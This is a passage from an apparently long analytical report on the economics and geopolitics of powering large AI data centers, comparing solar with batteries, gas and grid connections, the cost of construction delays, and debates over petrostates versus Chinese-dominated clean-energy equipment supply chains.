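The model may underestimate the cost of delay during a chip shortage because it assumes that a developer whose site is late also buys its chips later. A company whose chips had already arrived would have to store them while they lost value, and would miss out on the more than $2 billion they could have earned that year at full capacity. An AI developer could also fall behind its competitors. Phillips-Robins and colleagues discuss both risks but include neither in the $543 million estimate. Speed would be worth much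 less if chips became plentiful. A data center that opens during the shortage may still be running when rents are lower, and expensive electricity could then become a serious disadvantage.

A year's delay costs more than a doubling of American electricity prices, but a larger price gap can outweigh a delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that British industrial prices are about three times the American level. By their figures, paying British prices would cost the American site around $880 million, more than the cost of the ten extra months that British projects take. Cheap power could therefore draw data centers away from places where electricity is very expensive, even if it rarely determines the choice between two American states. Tax breaks can also be worth as much as a faster build. India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign-owned data centers, which could save an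 eligible site over half a billion dollars and, in an optimistic case, move India above the United States.

### When the fastest power is solar

None of this counts against solar power if solar is the quickest source available. The Carnegie model has no solar case, but its timelines allow a rough comparison. Baranko and colleagues' two-year estimate is at the low end of their own ranges, quoted by Epoch AI, of one to two years for land and permits and another one to two for construction. The Carnegie timelines start after a project has its permits, so the comparable figure for solar is the construction time of 12 to 24 months, compared with 18 for gas and 30 for a grid connection. Solar would beat the grid by at least six months, which is worth about $350 million, but it could finish either before or after gas.

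Leaving out permits makes solar in particular look faster to build than it is. A developer who builds solar power for AI data centers of 100 MW and more told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that permitting was the main bottleneck, because the panels need so much land. A shortage of gas turbines would help solar. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028, though other suppliers can deliver smaller turbines sooner.

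Companies in the greatest hurry have mostly chosen gas so far. SpaceX expanded its power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, from 27 turbines to 69 between February and July 2026, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. In December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center powered mainly by solar.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend that governments speed up permits for clean on-site power and probably offer financial incentives for solar microgrids, even though they oppose energy subsidies for data centers in general. They think microgrids could compete with gas turbines on cost in very sunny places such as the American Southwest, Australia and Spain.

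However, they see solar microgrids as a bridge that would power a data center until its grid connection is ready. Gas suits that purpose well because a developer can rent turbines and return them. Solar panels and batteries take many years to pay for themselves, so the owner would need to keep using them after the connection arrived or sell their power to the grid. The site also has to be somewhere the grid will reach within a few years. Developers who followed this advice would look for sunny land near transmission lines rather than the cheapest, most remote desert.

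## The case that power passes from fuel exporters to equipment makers

A company that runs a data center on solar power instead of gas stops buying fuel and buys much more equipment. If many companies did this, countries that export oil and gas would lose customers to countries that make panels and batteries. Scholars of the geopolitics of the energy transition study how such changes affect states' influence. Much of their work predates AI becoming a large user of electricity, but their arguments apply to any industry that needs a lot of power.

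### Why sunlight might weaken petrostates

*A New World* (2019) argues that renewable energy could change the balance of power between states as much as the shifts from wood to coal and from coal to oil did. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) convened the commission that produced the report in January 2018, drawing its members from former ministers, officials and energy executives. Germany and two oil and gas exporters, Norway and the United Arab Emirates, supported the commission.

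Oil and gas are found in a limited number of places, and about 80% of people live in countries that import more fossil fuel than they export. Exporters can withhold supplies, as Arab oil producers did in 1973, or reward allies with discounts, as Venezuela did in the Caribbean. But nearly every country has usable sunlight or wind, and the commission quoted former American president Jimmy Carter's remark that nobody could ever "embargo the sun." A country that generates its own power from sun or wind has less to fear from fuel exporters, or from fighting near a shipping lane such as the Strait of Hormuz.

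Petrostates would lose income as well as leverage. Net exports of fossil fuels averaged more than a quarter of GDP in 2016 across the Middle East and North Africa, and across Russia and its neighbors. The commission thought Libya, Angola and South Sudan were among the most vulnerable exporters because they are both poor and dependent on fuel exports. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and the UAE also depend heavily on fuel exports, but the commission, though optimistic about renewables, judged them rich enough to adapt.

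The commission doubted that a country importing solar power from a neighbor would be swapping one dangerous supplier for another, because neighbors usually trade electricity in both directions and an importer can build its own plants. In *The geopolitics of renewable energy* (2019), Overland agreed that exporters of renewable power would have to treat their customers with care, since those customers could become competitors. Overland also cited a study that found 38 cases of energy sanctions between 1938 and 2017. The study left out electricity because so few cases involved it.

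The commission worried more about equipment. It wrote that no country was better placed than China to become the world's "renewable energy superpower." It also warned that a few countries or companies might come to dominate particular technologies, though it did not expect anyone to dominate renewable energy as a whole the way oil producers had dominated oil. Solar panels and batteries have become two such technologies. In 2024 China made over 90% of the world's solar modules and over 80% of its batteries, according to Brookings' *Electrostates vs. petrostates* (2026). No country supplies anything close to that share of the world's oil.

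### Electrostates

Many writers now call China an electrostate, in contrast to the petrostates. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the word can mean either a country that makes clean energy equipment or one that runs its economy on electricity. China's clean energy sectors produced more than 10% of its GDP in 2024. Electricity supplies about 30% of the energy that Chinese consumers and businesses use, a larger share than in the United States or the European Union.

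A country can be an electrostate in the second sense without being one in the first. Pakistan had imported about 50 GW of Chinese solar equipment by August 2025, which made it less dependent on gas from Qatar and more dependent on factories in China. The same would be true of a country that powered its data centers with imported panels. Tooze uses the second sense in *Electrostates v petrostates* when he writes that AI companies, which are due to spend $650 billion on computing in 2026, "are desperate to build out the US electrostate."

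Gocke and Deeks (2026), in *Electrostates, Petrostates, and National Security*, make one of the strongest cases that manufacturing equipment brings power over other states. They are law professors at the University of Virginia, and they describe three ways in which China could use its position:

- It could refuse to sell equipment to a country, or later refuse the replacements and updates that the country's existing plants need.
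- It could collect information through the equipment, for example about where a plant is and how much power it produces.
- It could switch the equipment off remotely.

Oil and gas offer only the first kind of leverage, and using it is expensive for the seller. If the United States withheld oil or gas from a customer, world prices would rise and American consumers would pay more. Gocke and Deeks expect that China could withhold solar panels with little effect on its own electricity prices. They also quote the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which warned Congress in 2025 that investment in AI data centers could make the United States more dependent on Chinese electrical equipment.

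Refusing to sell would still hurt China because, as Brookings notes, its manufacturers need foreign markets to escape fierce competition at home. Brookings also calls the contrast between electrostates and petrostates "greatly exaggerated." China gets about half its electricity from coal and holds enough oil to replace roughly seven months of imports, and these fossil fuel reserves protected it from the 2026 oil shock more than its solar panels did. But Brookings agrees that China will probably gain over the longer term, because it sells the equipment other countries buy to replace oil and gas.

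### Why petrostates might gain first

In *Everything You Think About the Geopolitics of Climate Change Is Wrong* (2020), the energy scholar Jason Bordoff accepts that clean energy will eventually reduce the influence of oil and gas, but expects some exporters to do well for decades first.

Some oil exporters could earn more as demand for oil falls, for two reasons. The producers with the highest costs will close first, leaving more of the market to Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the UAE. If the market shrank by a fifth while one producer's share rose from 30% to 40%, that producer would sell about 7% more oil. Prices might also rise, because investors may stop paying for new oil fields before consumers stop buying oil. Without new investment, output from existing fields falls by roughly 8% a year, or about a third in five years. Demand would probably fall more slowly, and the shortage would raise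 the income of any country that still had oil to sell.

Bordoff and O'Sullivan developed the argument in *Green Upheaval* (2022), an essay in Foreign Affairs. In an interview about the essay, *Jason Bordoff & Meghan O'Sullivan on the geopolitics of clean energy* (Roberts, 2022), they said the old and new energy politics will overlap, so for the next few decades governments will have to worry about both gas cutoffs and supplies of battery minerals. Bordoff had also suggested in 2020 that some petrostates could become electrostates. He expected Saudi Arabia, which has plenty of sunlight, to export solar energy as hydrogen or ammonia.

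Andreas Goldthau and several colleagues doubted that the transition would follow any single path. In 2019 they published four scenarios for 2030, which Bazilian, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Four scenarios of the energy transition*, describe as follows:

| Scenario | Main cause | Fuel exporters | Equipment makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Green Deal | Countries cut emissions together | International finance helps Middle Eastern petrostates adapt | Clean technology companies overtake oil companies on stock markets |
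| Dirty Nationalism | Each country puts itself first | They keep their existing business, under some pressure | Divided markets keep new technology expensive |
| Technology Breakthrough | Storage and long-distance power lines improve quickly | Russia loses income and faces unrest | China and the United States lead rival blocs |
| Muddling On | Renewables gradually get cheaper | Several face financial stress and perhaps turmoil | China builds large state-backed companies, while the EU and China lead separate clubs |

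Only the Big Green Deal scenario is good for both the climate and international relations, and Bazilian and colleagues think it comes closest to the future that IRENA's commission described. But they consider Dirty Nationalism and Muddling On at least as likely. Renewables get cheaper in both Technology Breakthrough and Muddling On, yet the winners differ, so falling prices alone don't determine who gains influence. Trade policy and relations between the great powers matter at least as much.

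### Will minerals be the new oil?

Some analysts expect countries to compete for lithium, cobalt and rare earth elements as they once competed for oil. Overland thinks they confuse minerals that few countries produce with minerals that are scarce in the ground. Most rare earths are fairly common, and cerium is more common than lead. China came to dominate production because it could mine them cheaply under weak environmental rules. When it cut off supplies to Japan in 2010, users looked for substitutes and investors paid for mines elsewhere. Manufacturers can also recycle most of these materials, whereas power plant operators have to keep buying gas because they burn it.

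This is a good argument against permanent shortages, but a temporary shortage could still give China leverage. Bordoff told Roberts that a new mine takes 10 to 15 years to develop and that, for lithium, cobalt and rare earths alike, the largest producer supplies more than half the world's output. O'Sullivan thought China had a significant advantage in the short to medium term, though she doubted that mineral producers would form a cartel like OPEC, because countries such as Bolivia and Australia have few political aims in common. In 2026 Gocke and Deeks cited rare earths as an example of the power that comes from dominating a supply chain, so the response to the 2010 embargo evidently had not ended China's advantage.

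The debate about rare earths is also less relevant to solar power than it may seem, because, as Overland explains, their main use in renewable energy is in magnets for some wind turbines. A solar data center depends more on lithium for its batteries and on the factories that turn minerals into finished equipment. Overland expects competition over energy to shift from natural resources to technology and intellectual property, which is close to the electrostate theorists' view.

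### Flow and stock

Fuel exporters' leverage differs from equipment makers' mainly because a fuel cutoff does harm sooner. Fuel is a flow that a power plant needs continually, while panels and batteries are a stock that the owner buys once and uses for years. (IRENA's commission uses the terms the other way round, calling sunlight a flow and underground fuel a stock.) If China stopped exporting solar panels, as Bordoff put it, "the lights would not go out." But when Russia stopped gas deliveries to parts of southeastern Europe in the winters of 2006 and 2009, people were at risk of freezing in their homes.

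Suppose two companies each run 1 GW of data centers, one on imported gas and the other on imported solar equipment. Neither has reserves or another supplier, and nothing breaks down. If imports stop, the first company's computers stop too, usually within hours, while the second company's keep running.

The result changes if both companies plan to double their computing every year. Without new equipment, the solar company stays at 1 GW while its plan calls for 2 GW after one year and 4 GW after two. After *t* years, the share of its planned computing power that is missing is

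$$s(t) = 1 - 2^{-t}$$

| Time since the cutoff | Gas stops | Equipment stops, steady site | Equipment stops, site meant to double yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% missing | 0% | 6% |
| 6 months | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| 1 year | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 years | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| 3 years | 100% | 0% | 88% |

An equipment cutoff can also do more lasting damage than a fuel cutoff. Suppose both end after a year, and the gas company has kept building in the meantime. It can turn everything on and return to its plan at once. The solar company restarts from 1 GW instead of the planned 2 GW, and it will remain half its planned size unless it can build faster than it had intended. The gas company loses more than three times as much computing during the cutoff, but about nine months after supplies resume, the solar company's total loss becomes larger. For a company that mainly wants to grow,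 a long equipment cutoff could therefore be worse than an equally long fuel cutoff.

The gas company can't expand without turbines, so it depends on equipment too. If it chose solar, it would no longer need fuel, but it would still need foreign suppliers to grow.

Reserves lessen the effect of both kinds of cutoff. A country with stored fuel can keep its plants running for weeks or months, though prices may rise sooner, as they did within weeks when the Strait of Hormuz closed in 2026. AI companies can tolerate high prices better than most customers. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, doubling the price of gas hardly reduces a data center's value. Threatening to raise gas prices would therefore give an exporter little leverage over these companies, but threatening to cut off their supply could give it a lot.

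Brookings proposes an equipment reserve that would let the United States keep building at an accelerated pace for six to twelve months after a cutoff. At the ratios Ember calculated for Las Vegas, a company that uses 1 GW and doubles its use every year would need 6 GW of panels and 17 GWh of batteries in reserve to cover the first year. A year later it would need twice as much. Unlike stored fuel, this equipment would supply power for years once installed.

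For at least the next decade, a supplier's power to refuse a first sale will probably matter more to fast-growing AI companies than its power to withhold replacements, though Gocke and Deeks think withholding replacements is the greater power. Existing plants eventually need new parts. If batteries last thirteen years, as Newkirk and colleagues expect, a group of sites with batteries of evenly spread ages would replace about 8% of them each year. But in a group that has doubled every year, half the batteries are less than a year old and almost none are near the end of their lives.

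Remote control is the most important exception to this. Solar panels need inverters, which convert their direct current into the alternating current that most electrical equipment uses. If a manufacturer could switch off the inverters from abroad, it could stop a solar data center as quickly as a gas supplier could stop a gas-powered one. Gocke and Deeks cite reports that American officials found undisclosed communication devices in Chinese inverters and batteries. They also cite a Reuters report that China disabled an unknown number of inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, but they give no motive. An owner could keep its inverters off the internet, although a hidden radio might still let the manufacturer reach them.

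### What the theories predict for AI

If IRENA's commission is right, solar power should let countries without much oil or gas host large data centers, and fuel exporters should have less power over those countries. A fuel crisis should also do little harm to data centers that already run on solar power. IRENA's director-general, Francesco La Camera, makes a similar point about whole economies in the foreword to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), where he says existing renewable plants were a "vital buffer" when Hormuz closed. The prediction matters most for countries that import their fuel, since a foreign gas exporter can't shut down a Texas data center that burns Texas gas.

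If the electrostate thesis is right, China will gain influence over how fast solar-powered AI can grow, especially where companies are expanding quickly and have no other suppliers. It would have much less influence over data centers already running, unless it could control their equipment remotely. Evidence for the thesis would include cases in which China delayed or withheld equipment and a government or AI company changed its behavior as a result.

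Bordoff and O'Sullivan's argument implies that the Gulf states will have money to invest in AI for many years, even if demand for oil falls. They could run data centers on their own gas or on imported solar panels. AI would also give them a new way to export solar energy. Bordoff expected Saudi Arabia to use solar power to make hydrogen or ammonia and ship the fuel abroad, but a data center can use the same power for computing and send the results through a cable.

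Overland's reasoning suggests that China's advantage in equipment will fade as buyers find substitutes and other countries build mines and factories. Influence over AI would then depend more on technology and intellectual property. The timing is crucial because a ten-year delay might be tolerable for a national power grid but very long for an industry that hopes to double every year.

In the scenarios of Bazilian and colleagues, the outcome depends on politics. Under Dirty Nationalism, countries would probably power AI with whatever fuel they had at home. Under Technology Breakthrough, the United States and China would each build AI within its own bloc, and other countries might have to choose between them. In *The Emerging US-China Energy Rivalry*, Tan (2026) thinks this kind of contest has already begun, between an American system based on fossil fuels and a Chinese one based on renewable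 energy. Tan sees AI as one of the things they are competing over.

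## What it costs to run a data center on solar power day and night

A new solar farm can produce daytime electricity for about $39 per megawatt-hour. A data center also needs power at night and on cloudy days, and recent estimates of the cost of a steady supply from panels and batteries range from under $50 per megawatt-hour at the best Chinese sites to $270 in West Texas. Solar power at the low end of that range is cheaper than power from most new gas plants, but a company would pay the high end only to save time.

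### Prices in 2025 and 2026

The table gives worldwide benchmark costs for new projects in 2025, from *Battery Storage Costs Hit Record Lows* (2026) by BloombergNEF, an energy research company owned by Bloomberg.

| New project | Cost per MWh | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farm | $39 | up 6% |
| Battery that can run for four hours | $78 | down 27% |
| Solar farm with batteries | $57 | not given |
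| Combined-cycle gas plant | $102 | up 16% |

A combined-cycle plant uses the waste heat from a gas turbine to drive a second turbine with steam. These plants became more expensive largely because data center developers were competing for turbines, and in the United States the capital cost of turbines doubled in two years.

Solar power became more expensive mainly for financial reasons. In PV Tech's *Solar LCOE saw ‘anomalous’ 6% rise between 2024 and 2025* (2026), the BloombergNEF analyst Jenny Chase says that borrowing costs rose in many markets and that the price of panels no longer affects the total much. Chase also blames the industry's own growth. On sunny days so many solar farms produce at once that midday prices fall and grid operators order some farms to cut their output (curtailment), so investors see more risk and demand higher returns. Dardour and colleagues, who put the global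 average at $44 in both 2024 and 2025, similarly found that equipment got cheaper but capital cost more, and that the average farm produced slightly less. An off-grid data center would avoid the midday price problem by using its own power, but its owner would still pay the higher interest.

Battery prices fell because manufacturers had built more factories than the electric car market needed, and they competed hard for other customers. They also improved their designs and kept switching to lithium iron phosphate, a cheaper chemistry. BloombergNEF's forecasts for 2025 were too low for solar power, at $35, and too high for batteries, at $93.

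Then battery prices rose in 2026. Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* reports that the average pack for stationary storage cost $89 per kilowatt-hour of capacity in BloombergNEF's December 2026 survey, up 23% in a year. The average for all battery packs rose 5%, to $117. Prices rose because storage projects bought more batteries than expected, lithium became more expensive, and American tariffs and Chinese tax changes added to the cost. Storage pack prices had fallen 45% in 2025, according to ESS News' *BNEF*, so even after the increase they were about 30% lower than in 2024.

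The rise in battery pack prices may be short-lived. BloombergNEF expects average pack prices to fall again in 2027, according to *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The price of lithium carbonate, an important raw material, had dropped from a peak of about 210,000 yuan a ton to around 80,000, and an executive at the Chinese manufacturer Envision estimated that this drop alone could cut the cost of storage systems by more than 15%.

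The 2026 increase in battery prices is small for an AI company. It adds about $280 million to the cost of the 17 GWh of batteries in Ember's design for a 1 GW site, which is 0.6% of the $44 billion cost of the servers. A shortage could matter more, because supplies of some lithium iron phosphate cells ran tight during the year and late batteries would delay the whole site.

### From a sunny noon to a full year

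Storing a megawatt-hour at noon and using it at night costs about $65, according to an Ember estimate from late 2025 that appears in pv magazine USA's *Analysis finds “anytime electricity” from solar available as battery costs plummet*. Ember assumed that a large battery costs $125 per kilowatt-hour to install, including $75 for Chinese equipment, and lasts 20 years. If a share *s* of the electricity passes through the battery, the average price is roughly

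$$\text{price} = \text{solar cost} + s \times \text{storage cost}$$

Ember's example stores half of a day's output, and half of $65 added to a solar cost of $43 gives $76. BloombergNEF's $57 for solar with batteries would fit a share of just over a quarter, which is enough to serve the evening but not the whole night. A data center with a constant load would take about 17 of every 24 hours of power from its battery, or 71%, and the price would be

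$$\$43 + 0.71 \times \$65 \approx \$89$$

A solar-powered data center needs more panels than an average day requires, so that it can keep running in cloudy weather. Ember's design for Las Vegas uses 6 GW of panels to supply a constant 1 GW in 97% of hours, and its electricity costs $104 per megawatt-hour. The panels produce at least 28.8 GWh on an average day and the data center uses 23.3 GWh, so at least about a fifth of the electricity is lost or never used.

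The $104 estimate uses weather from 2005 to 2023 and worldwide average prices in 2024, including $165 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, according to Carbon Brief. At Ember's later price of $125, the batteries would cost $680 million less. Spreading that saving over 20 years at 7% interest would lower the price of power to about $96. But a developer in Las Vegas would not get worldwide average prices, because American tariffs and technical standards can push battery equipment alone to $100 per kilowatt-hour or more, compared with the $75 that Ember assumed.

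Equipment prices and interest rates can matter as much as sunshine. *IRENA*, an Energy-Storage.news article on the agency's study of round-the-clock renewables, gives a range of $54 to $82 for steady solar power in regions with good resources. Among 252 Chinese solar projects, the cheapest could supply steady power for $30 at 90% reliability and $46 at 99%. Dardour and colleagues estimated $113 at only 95% reliability for Las Vegas, one of the sunniest cities in the United States. They found that large batteries cost less than $70 per kilowatt-hour to install in China and about $140 worldwide. They attribute the price of plain solar power in the United States, nearly twice that in China, to permitting delays, slow grid connections and more expensive supporting equipment. They also found that a country's economic conditions explain 2.3 times as much of the variation in financing costs as the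 choice of technology does.

### How much reliability is worth buying

An AI company might expect to need power in every hour of the year, but the last few hours are very expensive to cover with panels and batteries. Newkirk and colleagues compared the cost of those hours with the computing that an outage would prevent. They valued an hour on an H100 chip at $2.40, a market rent from May 2025. With its share of the server and cooling, each chip uses roughly one kilowatt-hour in that time, so a kilowatt-hour of electricity supports about $2.40 of computing. Raising reliability from 90% to 99% adds nine hours of computing in every hundred:

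$$0.09 \times \$2.40 \approx \$0.22\ \text{per kWh}$$

Newkirk and colleagues put it at about 20 cents. Going from 99% to 99.9% is worth only a tenth as much. They found that panels and batteries could run the chips 99% of the time for less than that was worth in every American climate zone they tested except Seattle's, but that 99.9% was not worth its cost in any of them. Handmer's plan to run chips more than 99.9% of the time on solar alone would therefore require more panels and batteries than are worth buying, unless equipment became much cheaper or an hour of computing much more valuable. An operator could also lose less than the 1% of downtime suggests, because its batteries give it hours of warning to pause less urgent jobs or move them to another site.

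Some of the shortfall is seasonal, because panels produce a surplus in summer and too little in winter. A battery that filled and emptied only once a year would almost never earn back its cost. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) proposes using the surplus to make hydrogen from water, storing it in underground salt caverns, and turning it back into electricity with fuel cells. For a 1 GW data center, the paper estimates that adding hydrogen would save $1.1 billion a year compared with batteries alone.

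That saving is about $126 per megawatt-hour, more than Ember's price for power available in 97% of hours. It is so large because relying on batteries alone becomes extremely expensive as a site approaches perfect reliability. An owner who accepted 97% or 99% reliability, or kept a few gas generators, would save much less. The site would also need a suitable salt formation nearby. The paper describes data centers as a possible first market for electrolyzers and fuel cells, so a developer could not count on buying them quickly.

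### A map of the United States

Newkirk and colleagues (November 2026) made the most detailed comparison so far of ways to power an American AI data center. They divided the continental United States into 4,317 hexagons and modeled a site with 100,000 H100 chips in each. They calculated each site's hourly demand, including cooling in the local climate, and searched for the cheapest version of three systems: solar with batteries, a gas plant with diesel backup, and a grid connection. The off-grid systems had to meet full demand in at least 99% of hours in a typical year, even as panels and batteries aged.

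They also compared two ways of wiring a solar site. Panels and batteries supply direct current, and chips run on it, so a site that uses direct current throughout needs no inverters and wastes less power. In the Permian Basin of West Texas, electricity cost $270 per megawatt-hour with this design and $330 with ordinary alternating current, a difference of $570 million over the life of the site. However, some safety equipment for large direct-current systems is not yet on the market, and most electrical workers train on alternating current, so a developer who ordered a system today might pay closer to $330.

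The cost of solar power varied widely between sites because it depends largely on a site's worst five days. Power cost $210 per megawatt-hour at the dry site in Colorado and $610 at the foggy one in California, a difference of about $320 million a year for 100,000 chips, not counting cooling. A company that insisted on solar alone would have a strong reason to move to dry country, but much less reason if it kept generators for the worst days.

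The choice also depends on size, because solar power costs about the same per megawatt-hour at any size, while gas power gets much cheaper as the plant gets larger. In eastern Colorado, gas and solar cost the same for a data center of about 30 MW, and gas was cheaper above that size. The largest AI sites need far more than 30 MW. Leaving aside how long each option takes, Newkirk and colleagues found that gas was cheaper than solar for large sites in most of the country, and that the grid was generally cheaper than both.

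### Adding the cost of waiting

They then counted time as a cost. Their speed-adjusted cost adds the value of computing that a company misses while it waits for power:

$$\text{LCOE}_{\text{adj}} = \frac{\sum_{t=0}^{n} (C_t + V_t)/(1+r)^{t+0.5}}{\sum_{t=0}^{n} E_t/(1+r)^{t+0.5}} \qquad V_t = N \times p \times H_t$$

*C*, *E* and *r* are the costs, energy and discount rate of an ordinary LCOE, and the extra half year treats each year's spending as if it fell mid-year. *V* is the value of the missed computing, *N* is the number of chips, *p* is the hourly rent per chip, and *H* is the number of hours the chips spend waiting in year *t*. At a rent of $2.40 per chip per hour, each extra year of waiting adds roughly 22 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour the site later uses. That is four times the price of grid electricity in Houston, so differences in waiting time largely determine the result.

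Newkirk and colleagues assumed that a solar site takes two years, a gas plant four, and a grid connection two and a half to five years, depending on the state. The table gives the share of locations where each source was cheapest, first with these assumptions and then with a shorter wait for gas.

| Time to build the gas plant | Solar | Gas | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 85% | almost none | 15% |
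| Three years | about 55% | 35% | 9% |

In the first case, the grid was the best option in places such as Maine, which has the fastest connections in the country, and in East Texas and Georgia, where industrial electricity costs less than six cents per kilowatt-hour and a connection takes three years. Solar was the best option in upstate New York, which has equally poor sunshine but a longer queue. When gas took three years, it was the best option in much of the upper Midwest, Appalachia and the Pacific Northwest.

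The percentages are shares of land, since each hexagon counts equally whether or not anyone would build there. Technical assumptions hardly affect them. In the first case, the second-cheapest option came within one cent per kilowatt-hour of the cheapest in only 3.5% of locations, and reasonable changes to battery efficiency or life moved the cost of solar by only a few percent. The discount rate matters more. Raising it from 3% to 12% changes the cost of a solar system by 27 to 43%, depending on the design.

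The time estimates are the weakest part of the study. Newkirk and colleagues based the wait for a grid connection on how long power plants have waited, since nobody has comparable records for data centers. They also assumed that a developer could buy thousands of acres without delay. Most importantly, they did not test gas at the speed that some developers have achieved. The Carnegie model assumes that on-site gas takes 18 months, compared with 36 months in the faster case above and 24 months for solar. If a developer can get gas power that soon, solar is no longer faster, and on cost alone gas was already ahead at most large sites. Solar's share of the map would then be far below 55%. It would grow again if small turbines and engines sold out, as large turbines have.

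### The same region, with gas ahead

S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) compares gas and solar for a hypothetical 627 MW data center in West Texas that opens in 2028. A combined-cycle gas plant would supply it for $61 per megawatt-hour, and solar panels with batteries for $130, before any tax credits. Over 20 years, the gas plant would cost $2.9 billion and the solar system $6.2 billion.

West Texas is one of the best places in the world to burn gas because it produces so much. Dardour and colleagues put the cost of electricity from new gas plants at $50 to $60 where fuel is cheap, but close to $100 in Italy, Germany and Japan. S&P Global's data center is also nearly five times the size of the one Newkirk and colleagues modeled, which lets it use a larger and more efficient plant.

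Neither of S&P Global's systems would keep the chips running all year. A single gas plant is down for repairs about 2% of the time and for planned maintenance another 7%, so the data center would be without power for up to 33 days a year. At S&P Global's prices, adding the 30 to 70% extra capacity that the IEA considers necessary would raise the cost of gas power to between $70 and $82, still far below $130.

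S&P Global's solar design has 2.7 GW of panels and 9 GWh of batteries. It assumed that all the electricity would pass through the battery, which exaggerates the losses because the data center could use much of the daytime power directly. But the larger problem is that S&P Global sized the system for average days, so the site would run short of power during several cloudy days in a row or when snow covered the panels. Ember's design has about 40% more panels and 18% more storage per gigawatt of demand, and would cost roughly $175 per megawatt-hour at S&P Global's American prices.

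S&P Global also assumed that both systems would be ready in the same year, so its comparison leaves out any benefit from building solar faster. Its result doesn't contradict the finding of Newkirk and colleagues, who agreed that gas is usually cheaper for large sites if delay costs nothing, or BloombergNEF's view that solar with four-hour batteries can supply "a substantial share" of a data center's electricity for less than gas. Solar can cover sunny hours and evenings cheaply, but late nights and cloudy weeks cost far more, and S&P Global suggests that a smaller gas turbine might supply the power then.

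### From $57 to $270

The published prices differ mostly because the systems cover different shares of the year and the developers buy their equipment in different places.

| Price per MWh | Basis | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| $57 | BloombergNEF, worldwide average | Daytime and part of the evening |
| $89 | Calculation from Ember's storage cost | A full day and night in average weather |
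| $104 | Ember, Las Vegas at worldwide 2024 prices | 97% of hours |
| $130 | S&P Global, West Texas at American prices | A full day and night in average weather |
| $175 | Ember's design at S&P Global's prices | About 97% of hours in a very sunny place |
| $270 | Newkirk and colleagues, West Texas | 99% of hours, with aging equipment |

American prices account for much of the difference between $104 and $175. The stricter reliability standard explains some of the rest, but probably not all of it, since raising reliability from 90% to 99% added only $16 at the cheapest Chinese sites. Newkirk and colleagues also used American cost data published in 2023 and 2024, before battery prices fell steeply in 2025. Their results are in 2022 dollars, so the true gap is somewhat wider than it looks. They sized each system for a typical year of weather, and the cost was usually about 4.5% higher when they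 tested real years from 2010 to 2023.

A developer building in West Texas now, without tax credits, would probably pay $175 to $270 for solar power that is available in 99% of hours. Dardour and colleagues expect the cost of steady solar power at good sites to fall by about 40% by 2035. If it does, Ember's design at American prices would cost about $105, still more than gas power costs in West Texas today.

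### What a lost year costs

A company might pay such prices if solar let it start sooner. With 100,000 chips at $2.40 an hour, a year of computing is worth

$$100{,}000 \times 8{,}760\ \text{h} \times \$2.40 \approx \$2.1\ \text{billion}$$

The servers draw about 91 MW on average, or 800,000 megawatt-hours a year, excluding cooling. At $270 per megawatt-hour instead of the $55 that grid power costs in Houston, the company would pay about $170 million more a year. Over 25 years, the extra payments have a present value of $2.0 billion at a 7% discount rate, so starting one year sooner would roughly cover them.

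In the Carnegie model, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs only $543 million for a site of similar size. At that cost, solar would have to arrive nearly four years sooner. The table repeats the calculation for lower solar prices, assuming that the cost of a delay is proportional to its length.

| Price of solar power | Extra cost today | Head start needed if a year is worth $2.1 billion | If a year is worth $543 million |
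|---|---|---|---|
| $104 | $0.5 billion | 3 months | 10 months |
| $175 | $1.1 billion | 6 months | 2 years |
| $270 | $2.0 billion | 11 months | 3 years and 8 months |

The two values differ mainly because Newkirk and colleagues count a year's delay as the loss of a full year's rent, whereas in the Carnegie model the profits are mostly postponed. Revenue per megawatt is similar in both studies.

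Newkirk and colleagues justify their figure on the grounds that a company could always rent out its chips at the market price. This holds for chips the company already has, but if another site has room for them, they can earn that rent there, and the delay costs much less. Developers usually take delivery of chips last, when the building has power, and don't pay for them until then. If the site is late, they can often buy a newer model. The Carnegie value is therefore closer to the truth for an ordinary developer.

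A company would lose the full $2.1 billion if its chips had already arrived and sat idle. An intermediate case is a company that loses a year of business outright, for example because a customer signs with a competitor. It would avoid about $0.8 billion in costs for that year, at Epoch AI's $8.5 million per megawatt, so it would lose about $1.3 billion.

Companies that sell access to their own models may lose more than that. If OpenAI or Anthropic can earn over $100 million per megawatt, as Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate, a year without a 91 MW site could cost either company $9 billion in sales, but only if it had no other computers to serve those customers. The premium SpaceX expects for quick delivery suggests a smaller loss of about $1.6 billion a year for a site this size, or $0.5 billion if only a third of the premium is for speed. The $1.6 billion figure is close to the value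 Newkirk and colleagues use, and the $0.5 billion figure is close to Carnegie's.

Their map depends on the chip rent they assume, $2.40 an hour. For each location, they calculated the break-even rent, at which solar and the grid would be equally attractive, and the median was $1.61 an hour. If rents fell by a third, solar would beat the grid in only about half the country. Carnegie's $543 million works out to 62 cents per chip-hour. The break-even rent is below a dollar only in very sunny regions, so at Carnegie's value solar could beat the grid only there, if anywhere, at least until equipment gets cheaper.

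A high value for speed therefore strengthens the case for solar power more than the case for building in the desert. A company that would lose $2 billion a year by waiting could justify panels and batteries even in upstate New York, if it already had land and permits there. A company that would lose $500 million a year would consider them only where sunlight is strong and grid connections are slow, and gas power might be ready first.

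## Where large AI data centers are going, and what powers them

Developers have already made many of the choices that the cost studies are meant to predict. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, and American data centers that generate their own power nearly always burn natural gas. Texas has more of the largest sites than any other state. It is sunny, but it also has cheap gas and quick permits. Ohio and Virginia, which are less sunny, come next.

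### The world map

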